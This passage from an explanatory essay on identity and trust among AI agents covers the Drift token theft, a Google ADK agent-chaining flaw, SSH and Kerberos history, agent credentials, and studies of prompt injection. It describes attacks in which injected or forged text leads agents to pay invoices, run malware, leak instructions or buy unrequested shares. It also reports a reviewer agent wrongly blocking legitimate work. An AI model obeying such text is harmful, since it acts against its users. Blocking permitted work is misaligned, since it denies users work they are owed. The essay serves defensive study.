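2. The intruder next got into the part of Amazon's cloud service where Drift ran, and took customers' tokens.
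3. From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems.
4. The intruder then searched this data for more credentials, including passwords and keys to other cloud services.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the last two steps in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* and think the theft was mainly meant to harvest credentials. The worm had likewise used each account it broke into to look for others.

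Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. By September, only 22 companies had confirmed that it affected them. The larger figure counts organisations that the stolen tokens may have exposed, and some of the organisations that had not come forward may have found no damage or chosen not to announce it.

Drift's language model played no part in the intrusion. The same thing could have happened to any program that held so many customers' tokens, so the case is evidence about stored credentials, not about how agents behave. The intruder also did not need a flaw in Salesforce, which accepted valid tokens from an application its customers had approved. A customer who reviewed its Salesforce connections would have seen an entry for Drift but none for Salesloft's GitHub account, even though whoever controlled that account was two steps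 from the customer's records.

Narrower connections limited the harm in one case. The intruder also had tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on 9 August to read mail at a few organisations that used Google's email service. Larsen and colleagues note that these tokens gave access only to mailboxes that customers had specifically connected to Drift.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but according to Krebs on Security (2025) it did not say that anyone had already stolen tokens. Google warned the public on 26 August. Cancelling the tokens did not disable the passwords and keys that the intruder had found in the exported data, so each customer had to search its own records for these and replace them.

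Another theft followed in November, through Gainsight, a company whose software also connects to Salesforce. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers hit by yet another third-party vendor breach* reports that it may have affected more than 200 Salesforce systems. Gainsight had itself been a victim of the Drift theft, and Google considered the same group of criminals probably responsible for both. TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* traces the second theft to credentials from the first. The link is less certain than this account suggests, because Gainsight had not explained how the attackers obtained its customers' tokens when CyberScoop published its report.

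### A public agent that could start a privileged one

The intruder in the Drift case stole tokens from their holder, but a flaw in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) project allowed an outsider to exploit an agent's access without stealing anything first. ADK is a library for building agents. Google keeps the library's Python version in a public GitHub repository, where it used several agents to handle contributions in 2026. The flaw was in the setup of these agents, so it did not affect the library or programs built with it.

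*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two of the agents. The first read pull requests (proposed code changes) from anyone on the internet, but could only label them and comment on them. The second had more power, and started only when a trusted account, such as a project member's or collaborator's, wrote a comment beginning with "@gemini-cli". But the first agent posted its comments from adk-bot, an account that was a collaborator. An outsider who could get the first agent to begin a comment with "@gemini-cli" could therefore start the second and choose its instructions.

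Lisichkin, a researcher at Pillar Security, demonstrated this on a copy of the setup, using a pull request that presented the comment as a routine step. GitHub identified adk-bot correctly, and the rule about trusted accounts worked as written. Google had in effect put adk-bot in a trust file without allowing for the influence strangers could have on what it wrote.

The damage would have been limited. Lisichkin could use the second agent to obtain a token that allowed editing other people's comments and approving changes, but not adding code to the project. An attacker could have used the token to make it look as if a maintainer had requested a review of a malicious change and the agent had approved it. A person would still have had to accept the change. For this reason, Google declined to pay a reward, but it tightened the repository's settings and credited the report.

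Meanwhile, Google had added two more agents with the same weakness. One analysed problem reports from the public and commented on them as adk-bot. The other wrote code to fix a problem when a trusted account commented "/adk-issue-fix". The fixing agent had access to adk-bot's long-lived token and a key to a Google Cloud project. A filter let it run only git and GitHub's command-line tool, but this did not contain it because git can start other programs. Lisichkin demonstrated that the token could be stolen but could not determine from outside how much access it gave. Google said a further internal review before any code reached its codebase reduced the impact. It had removed these agents by 2 July and confirmed a fix on 21 July.

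Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. That claim deserves some caution, because Pillar sells security for AI systems and demonstrated the first flaw on its own copy. The flaws are well documented, though, and Google acted on both reports. Lisichkin concludes that each part of the system was defensible by itself and that the danger came from the connections between the parts. Dunagan and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion about Windows networks, where many reasonable decisions to grant privileges added up to an unacceptable risk.

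### Keeping the map up to date

The main difference from 1988 is that trust relationships change faster. People edited trust files by hand, and NASA's weekly audit could more or less keep up. Heat-ray recorded logins over about a week and treated other privileges as largely fixed during that time. A program can start an agent, give it a token and connect it to ten others in a few seconds. A weekly audit may miss an agent that runs for four minutes. Lisichkin reported the first flaw in the ADK repository on 2 June and the second, in agents that Google had only just added, on 5 June.

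A better time to check is before creating each connection. When someone asks to let Documents change Bookkeeping's settings, software can calculate whether the new connection would complete a path from outside email to Payments. If it would, the software can refuse or ask a person. The calculation is fast even for a large network, because it only has to follow each connection once. Checking at this point also lets the software ask the person who wants the connection while they still remember what it is for.

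This requires a complete list of arrows, which nobody had for the r-commands because the trust files were scattered across machines and home directories. A company that runs all its agents on one platform can compile this list more easily, since the platform starts the agents and issues their tokens, and can record both. But the platform is also a valuable target, because whoever controls it can reach every agent it runs, much as the intruder in Drift's systems could reach its customers' records.

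Even a platform's complete records cover only its own systems. The path in the Drift theft ran from GitHub through Amazon's cloud to Salesforce, and none of those companies could see all of it. In the ADK case, a list of tokens would also have missed the path from the public to the second agent, because that path began with text that anyone could write and the first agent would read. A map that includes such paths needs an arrow to each agent from everyone who can write text that the agent will read. For an agent that reads outside email, that is anyone with an email account.

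## What cryptographic proof of identity changes

An r-command server did not require proof of which machine was calling or which of its users had made the request. Kerberos and SSH, which eventually replaced the trust files, require evidence that only the holder of a secret can produce, so a forged address no longer gets anyone in. Intruders still moved from machine to machine, though, because sites kept granting access almost as broadly and permanently as before.

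### Kerberos and a safer rlogin

Under Kerberos, a server learns the user's name from a central ticket server, which shares a secret with every user and machine at the site. If ruth wants to reach ucbmonet from ucbkim, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

1. Ruth logs in on ucbkim with her password. The ticket server sends a master ticket and a temporary key, which ucbkim can unlock only with that password.
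2. When ruth asks for ucbmonet, ucbkim uses the master ticket to request another ticket. The ticket server puts ruth's name in it and encrypts it with the secret it shares with ucbmonet.
3. Ucbkim sends this ticket on, with evidence that it holds the matching temporary key. Ucbmonet decrypts the ticket and reads the name.

Under the r-commands, root on ucbkim could send any name, but nobody there can change the name inside the ticket. Root can still steal the master tickets of people who are logged in, as in the attacks that Dunagan and colleagues studied, but cannot pose as omar if omar has not used the machine.

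Kerberos came with its own versions of some r-commands. In *Implementing a Secure rlogin Environment*, Kim, Orman and O'Malley (1995) doubted that it would suit the whole internet, because every client program needed changes and someone had to run the ticket server. Kerberos also kept one feature of hosts.equiv. According to the NIST report *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)* (Ylonen, Turner and colleagues, 2015), a user who has logged in through Kerberos can enter any account with the same name on every participating machine. Nobody has to approve or even notice each of these permissions.

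Kim and colleagues at the University of Arizona tried a smaller repair, putting the cryptography underneath rlogin, in the software that sends and receives packets. Two machines first agreed on a shared key, using public keys that the researchers had copied to each by hand. Every packet then included a code that only a holder of the shared key could compute, so a forger could not open a connection or insert anything into one.

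The researchers also gave each .rhosts line a third field, in which a user could require proof of the machine's identity, encryption, or both. The server matched machines by address, so its decision did not depend on the name service. These changes to the server took fewer than 90 lines of code. To test the modified server, the researchers wrote an rlogin client that forged a trusted machine's address. The client consistently got into an ordinary Berkeley server without a password but could not get into the modified one.

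This would have stopped the forged packets that reached Shimomura's workstation, but not an intruder who had taken over a listed machine, because the calling machine still chose the user's name and sent it as text. Kim and colleagues were extending the prototype to give different users different keys.

### The two SSH modes

SSH, or Secure Shell, dates from 1995 and has almost completely replaced the r-commands. It encrypts the connection and makes the server prove its identity first, which the r-command servers never did. The server signs with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. On the first connection, the user should compare the server's public key with a copy obtained some other way. The client then saves the key in a file called known_hosts and checks it automatically on later connections.

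SSH offers several ways for the caller to prove an identity in return, and host-based mode is the closest to .rhosts. Ucbkim proves its identity with its machine key and sends ucbmonet the username ruth. Ucbmonet then checks the .shosts file for a line that admits ruth from ucbkim. A forger can no longer pose as ucbkim, but ucbmonet still relies on ucbkim to identify the user correctly.

In public-key mode, ruth has her own key pair. She adds the public key to the authorized_keys file in her account on ucbmonet, and her SSH client signs with the private key to log in. Ucbmonet doesn't have to trust the username ucbkim sends, or even identify the machine she is using. The signature proves only that the caller has ruth's private key, so ucbmonet would also admit a thief who had copied it.

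| Method | Which machine is calling | Which user is calling |
|---|---|---|
| r-commands | Claimed, through the source address | Claimed by the calling machine |
| Rlogin over a secured network layer | Proved with a key | Claimed by the calling machine |
| SSH, host-based mode | Proved with the machine's key | Claimed by the calling machine |
| SSH, public-key mode | Not needed | Proved with the user's key |
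| Kerberos | Not needed, though a ticket can be limited to certain addresses | Proved to the ticket server, which puts the name in the ticket |

Public-key mode can also restrict what a caller may do. Ylonen and colleagues give the example of an authorized_keys line that accepts a key from a single address and lets the caller run only `date`, which prints the time, before the server closes the connection. They advise against host-based mode for unattended programs partly because it has no such restrictions.

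### How intruders moved between machines after SSH

In 2004, a single attacker broke into universities, companies, national laboratories, supercomputing centres and military sites that used SSH, and stole source code for Cisco's routers. Some sites had to disconnect for several days. The attacker did not need to forge an address, because doctored SSH clients recorded passwords as people typed them, and known_hosts files listed other machines where the same passwords or keys might work. Logs from one site record SSH connections to the machines in a known_hosts file immediately after the attacker read it.

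For an attacker looking for more machines to break into, known_hosts was more useful than the .rhosts files that the 1988 worm read, because it lists machines its owner has actually connected to, with the latest additions at the bottom.

Schechter, Jung and colleagues (2006), in *Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting*, measured how much such an attacker could find. They published a script that users could run on their own accounts and administrators on whole machines. It collected the addresses in known_hosts files and checked whether each private key was encrypted with a passphrase. The script disguised the addresses in a way that still showed which ones were on the same network. Volunteers sent in data from 173 machines with 2,477 user accounts:

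- The files held 37,765 entries for 12,035 different addresses. The best-connected 5% of users had entries for more than 75% of those addresses.
- Of 447 private keys, 276 (61.7%) were unencrypted, so anyone who could read the file could use the key.
- About 36% of the addresses came from accounts that contained an unencrypted key.
- From a typical machine, an attacker who followed the entries could reach over a hundred others at the second step and about 2,000 by the third.

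The last figure assumes an attacker who can break into every machine listed, perhaps through a flaw in the SSH server. A thief with one stolen key would get into fewer machines. The volunteers were not a random sample, so the share of unencrypted keys may have differed elsewhere.

In response to a draft of the paper, the developers of OpenSSH, a free version of SSH, added an option in March 2005 to store a hash of each machine's name instead of the name. When ruth types "ucbmonet", the client hashes the word and looks for a match, but an intruder who opens the file cannot read the names. The intruder can still guess, and trying every address on a small local network takes fewer than 256 calculations per entry. Hashing also hides where a stolen key might work but does not cancel the key. Schechter and colleagues considered hashing the entries in .shosts files too, but noted that administrators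 might then be unable to check whom the files admit.

By 2015 the number of keys had become a problem. Ylonen and colleagues report that some large companies had hundreds of thousands or millions of SSH keys for automated access, often with root access. Many organisations did not know how many keys they had or who held copies. Some keys gave test systems access to production systems. Ylonen, who created SSH, and his co-author Turner both worked for companies that sell key management software, and the report cites no survey for these numbers, so the largest may be unusual. But the mechanism would make such growth easy. An authorized_keys line, like a .rhosts line, stays until someone deletes it, usually gives access to the whole account, and often needs no approval.

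SSH's public-key mode therefore reversed only one of Berkeley's four design choices, the acceptance of a claimed identity. It allowed narrow permissions but didn't require them, and it did nothing about permanent grants or access that chains from one machine to the next.

Unattended programs also explain many of the unencrypted keys. A backup script that runs at three in the morning has no one to type the passphrase that unlocks its key. Writing the passphrase into the script helps little, since a thief who can read the key can probably read the script too. An AI agent that works overnight has the same problem.

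### How an agent can prove its identity

Newer systems avoid the stored key by having the platform that starts a program vouch for it. They give the program a workload identity, a cryptographic identity for running software rather than for a person. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a widely used set of specifications for this. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, show how to combine it with other existing standards for AI agents. In the earlier example, an agent that looks for receipts in an office worker's file store could prove its identity in these steps:

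1. **Attestation.** The platform starts the agent, and a separate program gathers evidence about it, such as which machine it runs on, which software it contains and who deployed it.
2. **Issue.** If the evidence satisfies the company's rules, an issuer gives the agent a name such as `spiffe://acme/agents/receipts` and a certificate that ties the name to a public key. The agent holds the private key. The certificate soon expires, and the platform replaces it automatically.
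3. **Token.** The agent proves its identity to an authorization server, which issues access tokens under OAuth. The server gives it a token for the file store and includes a hash of the agent's certificate in the token.
4. **Connection.** The agent and the file store connect by mutual TLS. Ordinary TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, usually makes only the server prove its identity. In mutual TLS both sides present certificates, and each signs data from that particular connection with its private key.
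5. **Comparison.** The file store checks that the hash in the token matches the certificate on the connection, and refuses the request if it does not.

The hash makes this a sender-constrained credential, a token that works only with a secret key held by the party it was issued to. Someone who finds a copy of the token in a log cannot use it to connect as the agent. One SPIFFE credential format lacks this protection because it is a bearer token, though a short-lived one.

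Mutual TLS has a practical weakness that affected OpenClaw in another form. If a proxy stands between the agent and the file store, the agent's secure connection ends at the proxy, which opens a new one to the file store. The file store then receives the proxy's identity instead of the agent's. DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), an extension to OAuth standardised in 2023, avoids this by attaching the proof to each request. The authorization server ties the token to the agent's public key, and the agent sends every request with a short signed statement that gives the request's type, its web address, the time and a unique number.

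A thief who copied both the token and a statement could at most repeat the same kind of request to the same address for a short time. The file store can prevent even this if it keeps a record of the numbers it has received. But DPoP does not sign the body of a request, so a malicious proxy could still change what the agent had asked for. Kasselman and colleagues also describe a method, based on the HTTP Message Signatures standard, that protects the body by signing a digest of it.

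These methods remove the weakness in Berkeley's identity check. Ucbmonet could not tell ucbkim from another machine that forged its address or took over its name. A file store that makes the checks above can tell the receipts agent from any program that lacks its key, whatever network connects them, so attacks such as Morris's would fail.

An attacker now has to get the key, use it from inside the agent's own machine, or control the issuer. Sender-constrained tokens would have made the Drift theft harder, because the copied tokens would have worked elsewhere only if the intruder had also copied the keys. Special hardware can stop anyone from copying a key, but Kasselman and colleagues leave it optional. Even with that hardware, an intruder inside Drift's systems could have sent requests from there until someone noticed. And whoever controls the issuer can give any program any name in the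 company's domain, much as an attacker who controlled a name server could make their own machine look like ucbkim. But a company can run its own issuer, whereas an attacker might control the records for a caller's address.

Central issuing also changes how an administrator finds out who has access. Ylonen and colleagues praise plain SSH keys because the permitted access is visible on the machine that grants it. They make an exception for OpenSSH certificates, where a server accepts any key signed by a trusted authority and often has no list of those keys. Similarly, the file store's rule might admit `spiffe://acme/agents/receipts`, but an auditor would also have to check which programs the issuer allows to have that name.

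### Signed Agent Cards

A signature on an A2A Agent Card proves who published that description of the agent. The publisher converts the card to a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, then signs those bytes and attaches the signature. A client repeats the conversion and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed the card's service address or list of abilities since it was signed, the check fails.

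Signing an agent's card helps most when the card comes from a registry, because the signature stays with the card and shows where it originally came from. The client still needs a reliable way to find the publisher's key. If it just follows a link in the signature, an impostor can sign a false card and link to their own key.

Anyone can also copy a genuine signed card and present it, so the client has to connect to the address in the card and check the certificate there to find out whether it has reached the agent described. Together, the signature and the connection show that the publisher named this address and that the client has reached it.

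### Standards and adoption in 2026

Kasselman and colleagues work for companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta. They published their proposal through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The proposal defines no new protocol. Lombardo recalls in *Assembly Required* that each IETF group had been approaching agent identity in its own way, although the tools for much of the work already existed.

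The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has since adopted the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group will develop the text, but the IETF has not yet approved it. Some of the parts are further along. In July 2026 the group was collecting final comments on its credential formats, and by September its method for signing web requests had reached the same stage, according to messages on the IETF's mailing list. Companies don't have to wait for these, because SPIFFE, mutual TLS and certificate-bound tokens are already available.

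Yaron Sheffer supported the proposal at a June meeting, before the group adopted it, but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards" (IETF, *WIMSE Interim*, 2026). Sheffer wanted it to explain when the group's own methods were sufficient and when an agent also needed OAuth. This is a fair complaint, because a developer could easily lose the protection by combining the right parts in the wrong way. For example, a token without the hash of a certificate is an ordinary bearer token even if the agent sends it over mutual TLS.

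Many agents still have no cryptographic identity. IAMDevBox (2026), a blog, reports that of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers analyzed, 53% relied on fixed API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. These figures are second-hand and count every published server equally, however much it is used, so the most widely used servers may have better authentication. Kasselman and colleagues call API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, partly because a key does not identify its holder and is hard to replace.

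A customer's program can avoid storing an API key by using workload identity federation, in which a service accepts proof from the customer's own identity system and returns a temporary token. The June minutes link to instructions for this from OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake.

### What the proof does not cover

A certificate or a signed card identifies a running program or the organisation behind it, but not whom the program is acting for. If a file store checks the receipts agent's certificate but accepts without proof that the agent is working for ruth, it is doing what SSH does in host-based mode.

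OAuth can supply the missing evidence. Ruth logs in at the authorization server and approves the agent's access. The server issues a token that names the agent in one field and ruth in another. Ruth's name now comes from a third party that has checked it, as it does in a Kerberos ticket. The file store can verify the server's signature on the token or, for some kinds of token, ask the server to confirm it.

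Even this token shows only that ruth gave the agent a certain kind of access, not that she wants a particular file deleted. The agent may ask her to confirm, but if it reports her answer itself, the file store must again trust the agent. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require the authorization server to make the final decision, for example after asking ruth through an app on her phone. This would have helped in the ServiceNow case, where the impostor could approve the agent's actions through the same channel as the original request. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing standard for asking users to confirm does not fit well when the need for approval arises mid-task.

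A signature does not make an advertisement true either. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that an Agent Card can list a skill but has no field for how often the agent gets it right. In Mittal's example, an agent accepts a request to summarise legal clauses and returns fluent text that confuses the parties' obligations, and nothing in the exchange looks like a failure. In a chain of three such agents, each right 85% of the time, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time if any mistake spoils the result.

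Mittal compares this to the used-car market in George Akerlof's model. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling. A reliable agent may likewise cost more to build but earn no more than an unreliable one. The paper makes an economic argument and reports no experiment, so it does not show that the market for agents is declining. Mittal suggests publishing test results with each advertised skill, trying an agent on tasks with known answers, and keeping a record of its past work. Such a record is useful only if an agent cannot escape a bad one by changing its name or claim another agent's record as its own, so it requires proof of identity.

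A certificate also remains valid after a prompt injection has changed what the agent is trying to do. Kasselman and colleagues prohibit giving the language model any credentials, so that injected text cannot make it reveal them. In a message to the working group, Bu (2026) goes further and proposes separating the part of the agent that plans in natural language from the part that uses credentials, which would have its own narrower rules. This separation can limit the damage, but the file store would still receive a correctly signed request from the right agent.

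### What an agent's identity should name

A line in a trust file named a machine and sometimes a user, and most people on Berkeley's network knew which machine or user it meant. "The receipts agent" is more ambiguous, because it could mean the company that operates the agent, a version of its software, the model that makes its decisions, or a single running copy.

| What the identity names | What this is useful for | Main weakness |
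|---|---|---|
| Operator | Contracts, complaints and legal responsibility | One misbehaving agent looks the same as all the operator's others. |
| Software version | Refusing versions with known flaws | Every update changes the name, so lists of permitted agents go out of date. |
| Model | Judging how the agent is likely to behave | The model's provider may replace it without telling anyone. |
| Running instance | Tracing and stopping one particular agent | There may be thousands, each lasting minutes, so nobody can list them in advance. |

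Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier that stays the same for as long as the identity exists. The company chooses what the identifier refers to. The certificate can carry further details, such as evidence about the software. This division seems sensible, because the file store's rules can use the stable name while its logs record the details.

Not everyone agrees that an agent is simply another workload. According to the minutes of a July IETF meeting, one participant objected that the draft confused definitions, and another asked whether a program with only an account name and a secret counted as a workload at all. This matters for an agent like OpenClaw, which a person may run on a laptop with no platform to vouch for it. The draft's proponents had suggested in June that the software that companies use to manage employees' devices might supply the evidence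 there, but that would not help someone running an agent on a computer that no company manages.

Some competing proposals start from the agent instead. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a draft from the Chinese technology company Huawei, aims to give agents independent identities. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, defines three public registries, one each for agents' identities, their reputations and independent checks of their work. It was still under review early in 2026 and few people had deployed it, according to *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that make payments. A blockchain record might help strangers recognise the same agent again, but it does not by itself reveal who runs the agent or what software it contains.

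Many agents share one identity because separate ones are inconvenient. A draft published through the IETF in August 2026 describes companies that create an agent for each chat channel or code project. The person who creates the agent usually has no authority to issue credentials at the services it will use, so all the agents in an installation end up sharing the same credentials. The services then cannot distinguish one agent's actions from another's.

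Sub-agents that use their parent's credentials cause the same confusion, because every request appears to come from the parent. A proposal presented at the July meeting would add a signed record each time one agent hands work to another. Agents can share a credential even when each use requires a private key, if they run inside the same program or send their requests through one component that holds the key. Binding a token to a key therefore keeps outsiders from using it but does not distinguish between the agents that share the key.

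The model is the hardest part to identify. In the design by Kasselman and colleagues, the agent calls the model as an outside service, so the agent's certificate can be correct without indicating which model answered. Mittal suggests that an agent's published description include its model's version, and that a change of version cancel the earlier test results. The file store could then refuse an agent whose model had changed until someone retested it. But this works only if the model's provider reports the change, because the platform that issued the agent's certificate can examine the agent's software but not a model running on another company's computers.

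## When a verified agent passes on an attacker's instruction

Even if every agent in a company had its own key and signed every request, an attacker could still misuse the agents' access by writing something that one of them will read. That agent may then ask a second agent to do something the second has permission to do. A program misused in this way is called a "confused deputy", a term that comes from a case in which a compiler destroyed a company's billing records.

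### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a slightly altered true story from about 1977. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run) in a directory called SYSX. The compiler wrote to a statistics file in the same directory, recording which language features people used. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.

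Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in SYSX too. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler write the output over the billing records.

The operating system correctly identified the program making the request, and that program had permission, so nobody had impersonated anyone. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's inability to keep apart the authority it got from the user who ran it and the authority it got from its licence. Programming the compiler to refuse certain file names would not have worked, because someone would have had to update the list whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

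Tymshare first added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler one for the debugging file, and the user had none for the billing file.

### The same failure between two agents

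In the company with six agents, Bookkeeping matches invoices to orders, and Payments pays whatever Bookkeeping approves. Suppose a stranger sends an invoice that contains a prompt injection:

1. Bookkeeping opens the invoice. Hidden text in it leads the model to approve the invoice without looking for a matching order.
2. Bookkeeping connects to Payments with its own certificate, presents a token tied to its key, and signs a request to pay.
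3. Payments confirms that the request came from Bookkeeping, that nobody changed it on the way, and that Bookkeeping has permission to request payments.
4. Payments sends the money.

Every check in step 3 gives the right answer. Bookkeeping is a confused deputy because it acts on a stranger's instruction with the company's authority.

Capabilities would only partly solve this. Hardy's compiler distinguished its own output from the user's, but had no way to pass that distinction to the operating system. A language model reads its instructions and the invoice together, so it may misidentify whose purpose it is serving. If Bookkeeping held capabilities only for known suppliers' bank accounts, hidden text could not make it send money to a stranger, but could still make it pay a real supplier twice.

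Recent papers apply Hardy's term to two different situations. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee isn't allowed to read the salary database, but the agent is, and it answers. Proof of identity helps here, because the database could check the employee's rights instead of the agent's. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term for an agent redirected by injected content towards an attacker's goal. The invoice case is of this second kind. The person who put Bookkeeping to work has the right to approve payments, so checking that person's rights would not reveal the attack.

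The money is sent only if both agents fail. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the attack depends on the receiving agent treating the request as authorized. It also describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission starts a new agent that has it, then delegates the forbidden action to the new agent.

### Whether the agent is just a compromised machine

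For Payments, Bookkeeping is equivalent to a compromised trusted host, a risk Unix administrators already knew about. An intruder with root on ucbkim could send requests that passed every check on ucbmonet, and Payments can't detect the problem any more than ucbmonet could.

But to misuse ucbkim, an intruder usually had to guess a password, exploit a programming error or forge the machine's address, and administrators could fix the error or require better passwords. Bookkeeping's job is to read invoices from strangers, so an attacker needs neither an account nor a programming error. The nearest Unix equivalent was the sendmail error that let outsiders add lines to a .rhosts file, and correcting the program stopped them.

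Recovery is different too. An intruder on a Unix machine often left evidence, such as an added line in a trust file. An agent misled by an invoice may have the same software, key and settings as before, so it would pass any inspection by the platform that issues its certificate. Replacing it with a fresh copy would not help if the copy read the same invoice.

An attacker who relies on hidden text has less control than one with root on ucbkim, who could send any request at any time. Hidden text works only if the model obeys it, and often only while the text remains in the conversation. Researchers have tried to measure how often models obey, and whether they are more likely to when the request comes from a peer.

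### Harmful commands from peers in 2025

In 2025, researchers gave agents a tool for running commands on a computer and tried to make them install malware. The command came directly from a user, from hidden text in a document the agent consulted, or from another agent that had read such a document and passed the request on. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the malware ran and connected back to them.

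The paper exists in two versions with quite different results:

| Source of the command | Earlier version, 17 models | Later version, 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| User | 7 obeyed (41.2%) | 17 obeyed (94.4%) |
| Hidden text in a document | 9 obeyed (52.9%) | 15 obeyed (83.3%) |
| Peer agent | 14 obeyed (82.4%) | 18 obeyed (100%) |

The later version tried six prompts on every model, which probably explains most of the increase. Its 100% figure is more alarming, but it is weaker evidence that models defer to peers, since only one of its 18 models refused the user. In the earlier version, at least eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, refused the user and then obeyed a peer, and only three models refused the peer.

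Even the earlier comparison does not isolate trust in peers. The second agent was told in its instructions that other agents would call on it to complete operations, so it had some reason to comply with such requests. The first agent also wrote its own request to the second, and may have left out the false urgency that made the original look suspicious.

The later version includes a smaller test of three of the models with narrower tools. When the second agent could only test a network connection, it extracted the address from the request and ignored the rest, so the attack failed. When the agent had a file-search tool that could also start other programs, the attack worked on all three models.

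These models date from July 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them several times over.

### Forged records and the models of 2026

Newer agents seem much better at refusing an open command, but they still pass on false information. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested Claude Code and Codex on 180 questions about fictional people and events. The answers were in a file store to which the researchers had added forged records. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was older than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

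In some runs the main agent searched the files itself, and in others it had to send a sub-agent, usually running a cheaper model. Claude Code's main agent ran Claude Opus 5 and its cheaper sub-agent ran Claude Haiku 4.5, while Codex used two versions of GPT-5.6. The table gives the number of questions, out of 180, on which the forgery changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Product and forgery | Main agent reads | Cheaper sub-agent reads | Sub-agent with the main agent's model reads |
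|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a senior archivist's note | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, a correction notice | 31 | 128 | Not tested |
| Codex, a senior archivist's note | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, a correction notice | 172 | 180 | Not tested |

An explicit instruction to the reader, the usual form of prompt injection, failed everywhere the researchers tried it. The forgeries that worked simply looked like records. The paper's title describes the first, second and fourth rows well, but in the last row the stronger model was nearly as easy to fool as the weaker one.

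Part of the explanation is that the sub-agent doesn't always report problems with a document. When Claude Code's main agent opened the five forged documents itself, it noticed the missing reference line in all 180 runs. The sub-agent's report mentioned the problem in only 96. A signature would have correctly shown that the sub-agent wrote the report and that nobody altered it, but it would not have restored the missing warning. In 21 of the 96 runs where the report included the warning, the main agent still gave the wrong answer.

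The experiment also complicates the 2025 finding about peers. Agents accepted the same forged report in 85% of trials when it arrived as the result of a tool call to a sub-agent, but in 46% when it arrived as a message from a peer. In a separate simulated test, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol never changed a correct answer merely because a peer asserted a different one, whereas GPT-3.5, a much older model, did so 58% of the time. Yet the three newer models accepted a forged document in at least 91% of cases.

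A wrong answer about a fictional archivist is less serious than installed malware, and the researchers forced the agents to delegate. The attack also failed in a code repository, where the main agent could check a claim with one quick search. In a 40-question test, a warning that the files might be unreliable reduced failures from 15 to 1.

Results from other 2026 tests vary widely with the setup. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that in a six-agent system, injections passed between agents succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 19% for direct attempts to override the coordinating agent's instructions. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes attempts to extract sensitive information from a coordinating agent and its sub-agents over A2A. One prompt failed in all five trials, but worked in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times.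 Five trials are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that a single refusal is weak evidence of safety.

Agents' apparent rank may also matter. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents with a lower-status role complied more often with another agent's unsafe requests. But *The Troy Moment* (2026) found that groups of agents working in a shared environment typically rechecked a peer's claim before acting on it.

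However, suspicion can also lead an agent to block legitimate work. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, placed a forged approval in a document that one agent summarised for another, which reviewed proposed actions. The reviewer never approved an unsafe action, even with no other protection, but the forged approval also led it to block 49% to 59% of legitimate tasks. Adding a model call that removed such claims before the review cut this to 7%. Without the suspicious text, though, the reviewer approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, which a separate check then had to stop. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a company's work could therefore succeed even if the agent never obeys a forged approval.

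### Instructions slipped into a session

The agents in these experiments were honest, and someone else had written the false text. A peer may also be malicious itself. In October 2025, Unit 42 described an attack it calls agent session smuggling, in which a malicious agent exploits a conversation that the victim started.

The attack relies on an ordinary feature of A2A. A session can last for many messages, and both agents remember what came before, so an agent that receives a task can ask questions about it. Unit 42 built a financial assistant that could see a customer's portfolio and buy shares, and a research assistant that it delegated news searches to. The attack then ran as follows:

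1. The customer asked the financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant.
2. Before answering, the research assistant sent a series of further messages in the same session.
3. The financial assistant treated these as part of the task and responded to each.
4. The research assistant returned the news summary, which the financial assistant showed to the customer.

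In one demonstration, the messages in step 2 looked like requests for clarification. The financial assistant answered them and gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the customer's earlier conversation. In another demonstration, the messages led it to buy ten shares the customer had not asked for. The customer would normally see only the news summary.

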